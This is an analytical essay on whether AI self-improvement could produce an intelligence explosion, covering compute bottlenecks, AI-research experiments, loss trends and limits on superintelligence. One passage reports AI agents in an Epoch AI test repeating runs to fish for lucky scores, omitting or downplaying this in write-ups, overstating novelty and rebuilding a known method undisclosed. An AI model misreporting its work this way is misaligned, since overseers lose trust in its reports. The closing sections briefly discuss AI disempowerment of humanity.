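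Tadepalli's model has several limitations. An AI that chooses research projects better than any human counts only as a more efficient worker at that task, so the model excludes an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It never reaches full automation, because some tasks always remain for people. Its growth rates come from different periods. The model includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but omits the compute they need for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

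### Can more thinking replace experiments?

A careful researcher can often avoid a useless experiment, or learn from a small experiment what would otherwise take a large one. To that extent, research labour can replace compute. But ideas that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, so researchers still have to run some large experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute.

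Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. It is like Tadepalli's σ, but for two inputs instead of many tasks. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a growing supply of AI researchers can keep research growing with a fixed amount of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute caps research effort however many researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because then a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion too.

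The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The method relies on how companies responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If they used a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes.

In the first version of the test, Whitfill and Wu measured compute directly and found an elasticity of 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible. In the second version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and found an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, hiring more researchers without running more of these large experiments would bring no progress.

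The two versions disagree because the largest models grew so quickly. A unit of computation became cheaper, but an experiment near the size of the best model needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout. If compute is priced per unit, this suggests that it can substitute for researchers, since companies shifted spending toward it as it became cheaper. But if it is priced per large experiment, companies spent a larger share on it even as it became more expensive, presumably because they could not do without it.

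Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio one news outlet reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments depends on this ratio, so the second version assumes that this number never changed. The first version uses better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, and it changed it enormously. The staff counts also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

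The value of each experiment may also change. If researchers can predict how a method will work at full size from experiments a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed. But AI researchers who became steadily better at learning from small experiments would need less compute for each discovery, so computing power would hold back research less.

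A middle case shows how much depends on the answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Here the elasticity is exactly 1. Ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times faster. If AI supplied all the labour and compute stayed fixed, self-sustaining acceleration would require r above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Most central estimates of r for software are between 0.8 and 1.8, so a moderate bottleneck of this kind could alone prevent an explosion.

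METR reported in November 2026 that research at Anthropic had sped up considerably, which rules out the most severe compute bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that extra labour has already made research about twice as fast without running into a shortage of compute, contradicting the strongest claims he has seen economists make. He adds that a shortage could still appear later, a possibility he always found more plausible.

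### How well does AI do research alone?

AI agents do best when they have a number to improve. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let various models work on it without help, starting from a method that took 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and all the techniques that worked resembled published ones.

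*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. The group chose a recent paper in which human researchers had invented a post-training method where a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had never seen that paper, to invent a method of their own that would beat a strong existing one, then compared their gains with those in the paper. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

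On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the figure at 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol could already see. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky variation would raise their scores. Their transcripts show that they recognised this effect, and Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as more novel than they were.

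Owen and Bye also tested whether the difficulty lay in coming up with the idea. The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without disclosing it, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate trial, Fable 5 was given the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result, so carrying out the idea was also difficult.

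This is a single task, and the standard was high because Epoch AI compared the models with a human idea that had succeeded, while many human ideas fail. A randomly chosen human team, given the same question and the same few thousand dollars of compute, might not have matched the paper either. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

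In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do research that has no single number to improve. They gave the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

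The agent did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. It failed mostly because of poor judgement. It proposed hypotheses much like the human authors', then rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance across dozens of revisions and raised many of the same objections as the human graders later did, but the agent responded mainly by adding caveats. It finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

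A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, which makes it less likely that one model or badly designed tools caused the failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work and had already answered the question in their own way. Companies have since released stronger models.

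Both studies measure whether AI can replace a research team, but AI could speed up a team without replacing it. A system that does the engineering in a day and leaves the judgement to a person could make that person several times more productive. People would still have to choose the projects and check the results, because current models are poor at judging their own research, and the misleading write-ups make checking slow. Liu and colleagues describe much the same problem in their survey of self-improvement, which lists obtaining valid feedback as one of two main obstacles to making it reliable.

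### Has AI begun to accelerate its own progress?

If AI is already making research faster, the models should be improving faster. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record that seems to show this. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token, a short piece of text, in a huge collection of writing. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the same kind of log(1/p) score as in the coin-flip example, averaged over the tokens it predicts, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining supplies most of a model's intelligence and that later methods mainly harness it.

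OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that they had not trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

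In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The size of the change depends partly on how slow progress was before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years through post-training and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but the loss does not reflect these gains. The sample of code was also small, and the way OpenAI's models divide text into tokens changed. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the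 measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

Even if loss really is falling faster, that does not show that AI is the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) offers another explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company solved its problems, applied what its staff had learned in the meantime and used the compute it had accumulated, loss would have dropped suddenly without help from AI. gw does not insist that this happened, but thinks people should rule it out before crediting AI.

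On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on why OpenAI's loss has suddenly departed from its earlier trend while two broader indexes of what models can do have stayed on theirs. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

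The best evidence of AI's contribution comes from METR's report on Anthropic, which attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration there to AI. Tadepalli thinks this is too high. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute, which also speeds up research. Once he accounts for that compute, AI's share falls below half. Part of the added compute would still be an indirect result of AI, but it requires money and chips, so it would not be available in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

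The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questions whether AI's help was the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, compares the two companies' scores on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Hardly anyone attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI assistance, because AI agents were not good enough at the time. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

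Davidson points out that progress did become faster, so anyone who denies that AI's labour was responsible needs another explanation. If the same research effort began to produce more progress, the returns to research were higher than people thought, which also makes an explosion more likely. But a single jump, such as the one reasoning models brought, may not happen again.

### The case that nothing has started

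In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi argued that the process Good described had not occurred once in the sixty years since Good's essay. He claimed that no system had kept improving itself without people, that every experiment had levelled off after one or two cycles, and that people had produced every major advance in AI design. He also claimed that the loss of successive models had fallen smoothly, with no sign of acceleration, and that each improvement was costing more, when self-improvement should have made improvements cheaper.

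The third claim has held up worst. OpenAI's figures now show a sharp bend, whatever caused it, and other measures had already bent before the paper appeared. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of capabilities had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. El Louadi's own chart could not have shown such a change, because he plotted predicted losses rather than measured ones. He calculated them from the growth in training compute using a scaling law, a formula that relates compute to loss, so the line was bound to be smooth.

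His evidence of rising costs has a similar problem. Yearly research spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were already scoring around 90%, so another 16-point gain was impossible. Costs have risen, but that does not rule out a later intelligence explosion, because people and investors were still supplying nearly all of the effort in 2025.

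The claim that experiments level off after one or two cycles was too strong when it was made, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had already kept improving for much longer. El Louadi's broader point still holds, because people supplied that system's language model. AI had also made small contributions to its own development by then. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. That gain is much too small to sustain a loop of self-improvement.

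His claim about major advances has held up best. The agents in the NanoGPT contest found no fundamentally new method, and those in Epoch AI's test did not come close to one that a human team had found. A general inability to produce new ideas is no longer a plausible explanation, because AI has solved famous problems in mathematics since he made the claim. AI may have done more inside the companies than these tests suggest, since outsiders can't see everything that happens there.

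El Louadi treats sixty years without an intelligence explosion as a reason to doubt that one is near. This is weak evidence, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do AI research, so an explosion could not have begun. The evidence against one would be much stronger if AI did almost all the research and progress still failed to accelerate.

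## Would great intelligence bring god-like power?

Even if self-improvement produced a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, it would still have to act in a world where biological processes are slow, materials are scarce and people have their own plans. Several critics think these constraints would keep it from having god-like power. They may be right even if human minds place no limit on what people can build.

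### Thinking and experiments

Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a machine more intelligent than people appears on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that not much happens the next day. He quotes a contrasting scenario in which the machine takes over the internet's idle computers within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins in a few hours more, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced devices.

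In his 2017 essay, Kelly has no doubt that AI will speed up science, but he denies that it will bring instant discoveries. He argues that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have written and thinking about it. Only experiments can supply the missing facts, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Simulations don't fully avoid this delay, because a simulated cell can run faster than a real one only by leaving something out. Someone then has to check against real cells, at the speed of real cells, that the omission doesn't matter.

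He goes too far when he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein explained the difference without any new measurement. Existing data can therefore support discoveries that nobody has made yet. But other scientists had explained the same data by proposing an undiscovered planet, and most astronomers were persuaded that Einstein was right only after further observations.

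The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy* adds that IQ is overrated in science, where imaginative or persistent people often succeed when the cleverest don't. This is a good reason not to expect much from a machine that is only good at IQ tests. But if we judge a superintelligence by what it can do, it would have to be imaginative and persistent too.

Intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain bacterium, the chemicals don't interfere with one another, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. A cleverer researcher could test half of them in a single mixture, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, and finish in ten weeks. An even better plan is to number the chemicals in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit, putting a chemical into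 a mixture if its number has a 1 in that place. If all ten tests run at once, the results give the right chemical's number after one week.

Kelly is right that thinking cannot eliminate the last week of testing, unless it leads to a faster test or a theory that makes the test unnecessary. But good planning has eliminated the other 499 weeks. Real experiments are much messier than this example, and later ones often depend on earlier results, so planning will usually save less time.

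### Is the environment the bottleneck?

Chollet argued in his 2017 essay that intelligence is always part of a larger system, so improving only the brain is like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. He likewise thought that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does. He concluded that people's environment, not their brains, now limits their intelligence.

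In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience to get from general learning ability to skill at a particular task, but he argues that it need not be much. An AI that needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body would lose only three days. People have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which natural selection never prepared them for. But this reply doesn't show that an AI would need little experience. The amount could be small for one task and enormous for another, and nobody can work it out from the general principle that some is needed.

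Chollet also claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky suggests that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, but they still had to wait for computers to run their experiments, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. If they instead had processors 1,000 times as fast, he would expect a factor of five at most. These are guesses, and they allow for very large losses from bottlenecks. But Chollet's claim implies that faster thinking would make hardly any difference, which is hard to believe.

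### What very able people achieve

Chollet also argued that if the brain decided how much a person could do, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and would take over the world. In practice, he wrote, they do neither. Scott Aaronson answered by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. But we know of these three because they succeeded, so their cases can't show how often very able people succeed. To find that out, researchers have to choose people in childhood and follow them into adulthood.

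The psychologist Lewis Terman began to do this in 1921 with about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had IQs above 135. Many had successful careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who as boys scored too low on the tests to join the study, later won the prize in physics. This result fits Chollet's view, though Nobel Prizes are so rare that their absence from a group of 1,500 is weak evidence.

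The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, is a better test. Stanley gave children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for students several years older. The most able children all get nearly full marks on tests for their own age, but a much harder exam can show the differences between them.

In 2014, the psychologists David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 people who had scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning in the 1970s. About forty years later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. Together they had published 85 books and 7,572 research articles and obtained 681 patents. These rates are far higher than in the general population.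 A 2013 report followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. By 38, 44% had a doctorate, counting degrees in medicine and law, compared with a few per cent of American adults.

Even within the top 1%, participants in the top quarter later obtained more doctorates and patents, and published more scientific work, than those in the bottom quarter. Some of the gap between the participants and everyone else may come from family wealth or from the special courses many participants took. Comparing participants with one another reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

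Chollet was therefore wrong if he meant that exceptional ability brings no exceptional achievement, but right that it does not bring exceptional control over the world. More than nine in ten of the 1,650 were in none of the three elite groups, and the rest succeeded within universities, companies and law firms that other people had built. The data cannot show whether their success was proportionate to their ability, because IQ and SAT scores rank people against each other. Someone with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

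These studies also compare people who all have nearly the same kind of brain, so Yudkowsky thinks they reveal little about machines. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and Yudkowsky argues from genetics that it could not have contained many new parts either. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only 1 person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the separate genes strongly. Any complicated part of the brain must therefore be shared by nearly everybody.

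### Chimpanzees, tools and power

Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, involves a much larger difference. He asks people who argue that intelligence can't bring great power why their argument wouldn't also rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees. The question is a good test of arguments that appeal only to the environment, because humans and chimpanzees share the same one.

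Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain human success differently in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people get it from technology. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Our species is about 300,000 years old and has farmed for roughly the last 12,000. For some 96% of its history, then, it had brains much like ours but very little of the power that Yudkowsky's comparison attributes to those brains.

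Both explanations are partly right. A chimpanzee that grows up in a library does not become an engineer, so intelligence is necessary for using what others have discovered. But those discoveries took billions of people hundreds of thousands of years. A machine would not need as long, because it can learn from what people have already written down. Narayanan and Kapoor's history shows that a mind needs tools and knowledge to be powerful, but not that a superintelligence would lack them.

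Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with people who work unaided. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it, since people can make its abilities part of their own. They allow for exceptions such as chess, where speed matters so much that a person using AI can hardly do better than accept its moves. In such fields, people with AI are as powerful as AI only while they follow its recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important fields to be like this. Whether they are right will depend on how often people can still improve on AI's suggestions.

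### What limits the returns to intelligence

Economists would say that an extra plane brings little return to an air force with no pilots to fly it. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggests thinking about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what else the task needs.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that could hold it back:

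- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and chemicals react at a certain rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complicated or chaotic to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight.
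- The laws of physics are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and computing requires a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, because a highly intelligent system can find ways round many of them over time, for example by building a bigger particle accelerator or replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells. He thinks such a system might defeat most diseases within five to ten years, which would be astonishing progress but far slower than solving everything almost at once.

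Biology is his main example. By his estimate, more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and he thinks more talented researchers could increase this rate at least tenfold. He notes that a small number of people make many of these discoveries, sometimes more than one each. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

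This evidence is suggestive, but it can be explained in other ways. The same researchers may keep succeeding partly because success brings them money and good colleagues. An idea that seems obvious in hindsight may have been one of thousands that looked equally promising at the time. And while a missed opportunity shows that cleverer people could have made a discovery sooner, it doesn't show that there are ten times as many discoveries for them to make.

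Others find Amodei too cautious. In *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, one reader doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or get round most of these bottlenecks. That is fair, but being unable to rule out a solution is not a reason to expect one. Some limits are also much harder to get round than others.

### Prediction and search

Take again a chaotic system in which forecast errors double every two days. If the error in today's measurements is e, then after t days it will be:

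e × 2^(t/2)

The forecast becomes useless when its error passes some fixed size. Measurements ten times as accurate make the initial error, e, ten times smaller, so the error takes about 6.6 days longer (2 × log₂(10)) to reach that size.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to show that some abilities are tightly limited, even for a mind with unlimited computing power. They note that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations predict less accurately than guesses based on the historical record. Engineers can build better thermometers, but they cannot remove the quantum uncertainty of atoms. Chaos can magnify that uncertainty until it affects large objects, so no machine could know everything about the future.

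Some things about chaotic systems remain predictable. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next July may still know how often it rains in July. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such statistical patterns. In some systems, however, the patterns also change chaotically.

Search has a similar limit. Suppose a problem consists of yes-or-no choices and the only way to find the best combination is to try every combination. Each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. Since a million is about 2²⁰, a computer a million times as powerful can handle only 20 more choices in the same time. If the old computer could handle 50 choices in a day, the new one could handle 70.

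In both cases, an enormous improvement in resources brings a modest gain, so a superintelligence with a planet full of computers could still fail to forecast next month's weather or find the best of 2^300 combinations by trying each one. But people usually want these answers for a practical purpose, such as keeping their crops alive or finding a good route, and there may be another way to achieve it.

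### Going round the problem

A driver who turns left or right at each of 60 junctions has 2⁶⁰ possible routes. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need more than 36 years to check them all and find the shortest. But suppose many routes meet again, so that the driver can be in only 61 possible places after the last turn, 60 after the turn before, and so on. The computer can then work forward one junction at a time and store only the shortest way to each place, because a longer way there can never be part of the shortest route. This takes 3,660 additions, which a computer can do in a tiny fraction of a second.

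Someone noticed that the problem had a structure that made most of the search unnecessary, so no more computing power was needed. Not every problem has such a structure. Computer scientists widely believe that some important problems have no fast method that always gives the best answer, although nobody has proved this. Even for these problems, a solver can often find a good enough answer or avoid the difficult cases.

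Unpredictable systems are also easier to control if someone can intervene often. Some fighter aircraft are so unstable that no pilot could fly them unaided, but their computers measure and correct the aircraft's motion many times a second. The computers don't have to predict where a small disturbance would lead a minute later. In the forecasting example, errors grow by only 41% between daily corrections. Correction works only if the controller is strong enough to push the system back. Nobody can do that with the weather, though a farmer can prepare for a dry season by building a reservoir.

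Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a related point against Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argued that machines will never rule the world. They held that a machine acting in natural surroundings would need exact predictions, which mathematics cannot provide for complex systems. Rapaport answers that people act in the same surroundings without exact predictions. A self-driving car, for instance, only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, not a proof that it will never crash. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith consider only today's kinds of mathematical model.

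People would find it hard to predict which limits a cleverer mind could avoid. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in 1517. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. A superintelligence might likewise use methods that people could not recognise as solutions until they saw them work. This is a reason not to be too sure of any particular limit. But the same argument would support almost any claim about what a superintelligence could do, so it can't make one claim more likely than another.

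The economist Noah Smith suggests in Noahpinion (2026) that there may be many regularities too complicated for people to understand but not too chaotic for AI to use. He calls them "cloud laws". His main example so far is language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation with little success, and then language models learned to converse without anyone writing such rules down. Smith wonders whether economies or turbulent air might be similar. If they are, AI could control some things that people have wrongly thought impossible to predict.

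### Where thought is nearly enough

Mathematics and programming come closest to Kelly's thinkism, because AI can do most of the work without waiting for experiments. If intelligence can bring sudden leaps anywhere, it should do so in these fields, and in 2026 it did. Besides the results on prime numbers, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open for 87 years. Smith reports that Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help understand the solution.

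Smith also noted that little had changed outside these fields. Most people still went to work, sat at a computer and collected a salary, and productivity was growing at a decent but unremarkable rate. He quoted the investor Clifford Sosin, who thinks reasoning fills the gaps between known facts. In mathematics, code and most administrative work, those gaps are easy to fill and the answers easy to check. Most of the world is less orderly, and better reasoning does not produce new facts about it.

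Even programming requires more than thought. A program can pass every test and still not do what its users want, and the only way to find out may be to let them try it. The slow part is then waiting for other people, as it is when a company has to retrain its staff before it can use new software.

### Where experiments set the pace

The protein step in the scenario Kelly quoted has partly come true, but the rest has not. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, which had been one of the hardest problems in biology. For many proteins, it replaced months of laboratory work with minutes of computing. But it learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over half a century. AlphaFold got far more out of those experiments than people had, but it could not have worked without them.

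AI can speed up drug design, but the drugs still have to be tested in people. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on it. It had a candidate ready for laboratory safety studies in about 18 months, which is fast for the industry. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients received rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those on the highest dose and fell by 20 among those on the placebo. This is encouraging, but showing that a drug is safe and effective takes larger and longer trials. Even a much more intelligent designer would have to wait years for some side effects to appear.

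Experiments go faster when a machine runs the laboratory. In early 2026, OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. The model proposed mixtures, received the results and chose what to try next. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had reduced the cost by 40%. Robots let it run thousands of reactions at once, but it still had to wait for each round to finish.

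Some practical knowledge is not written down anywhere. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss knows exactly how the company makes them, because hundreds of small tricks are spread among its employees. He expects AI to recover such knowledge by recording what workers do and suggesting changes to try. He thinks this depends less on superior intelligence than on cheap sensors and handling a lot of data quickly. It also depends on workers agreeing to be watched.

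### Where other people decide

Predicting what people will do is harder than predicting proteins. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are already near the limit at forecasting elections and that most of the remaining error comes from chance. In 2025, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at such forecasts.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several AI systems have since drawn statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. One system ranks above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. In a recent tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans took the first two places and an AI came third.

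The comparison is imperfect because superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions the machines answered. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects to this and calls for a direct competition, though he has an interest in the result because he runs a company that sells human forecasts. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than they would have done by copying the market prices they were shown, and none demonstrably did better. AI has caught up with people, which we would expect if both were near a limit, but also if AI were about to overtake people.

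In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives the second possibility a 70% chance. He tries to estimate how much room is left from the size of past improvements, such as the advantage of the best human team over ordinary professionals, or of the best chess programs over grandmasters. By his rough arithmetic, if a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. Such a forecaster would be well worth paying for but still a long way from knowing the future.

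Power over people does not always require predicting what each person will do. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain may make it hard for even a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a particular person. But a campaign that changes the minds of 2% of ten million voters gains 200,000 votes, even if no one could have predicted which voters would change their minds.

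Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In two large sets of experiments published in December 2025, language models did change people's political opinions. One set tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the other set, conversations with a chatbot before elections in Canada and Poland shifted opposition voters by about ten percentage points.

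These are large effects for political persuasion, but they don't refute the prediction. People lose nothing by changing a survey answer, and few would regard voting for another party as an act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about an earlier test in which models persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. The volunteers in these experiments had also agreed to talk to a chatbot. In a real campaign, voters can ignore the chatbot, and the other side can use one too.

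Resistance of this kind differs from the other limits, such as the speed of cell division, because it responds to what the machine does. A government may change the law, a rival may copy a successful strategy, and a person who feels manipulated may stop listening. Amodei assumes a machine that respects people's laws and choices and so has to wait for their consent. A machine that did not respect them would be limited instead by how well people could resist it.

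## Does the danger depend on god-like ability?

A machine that is not all-powerful could still do enormous harm if it had enough power to overcome the people and safeguards in its way. How reassuring the limits on a Singularity are therefore depends on what kind of catastrophe people have in mind and how much power it would require.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people might live comfortably but would have no realistic way to influence the future. Disempowerment could happen without any sudden disaster, if people handed over one decision after another until they no longer had the knowledge or institutions to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not evidence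 for any of these outcomes without an explanation of why people could not stop the harm or recover from it.

### Weak and strong versions of the hypothesis

In their reply to Thorstad, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson describe the Singularity hypothesis as the claim that rapid technological progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. They distinguish a strong version, which requires the extreme growth that Thorstad doubts, from a weak version, which requires much less. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments in its favour and faces weaker objections.

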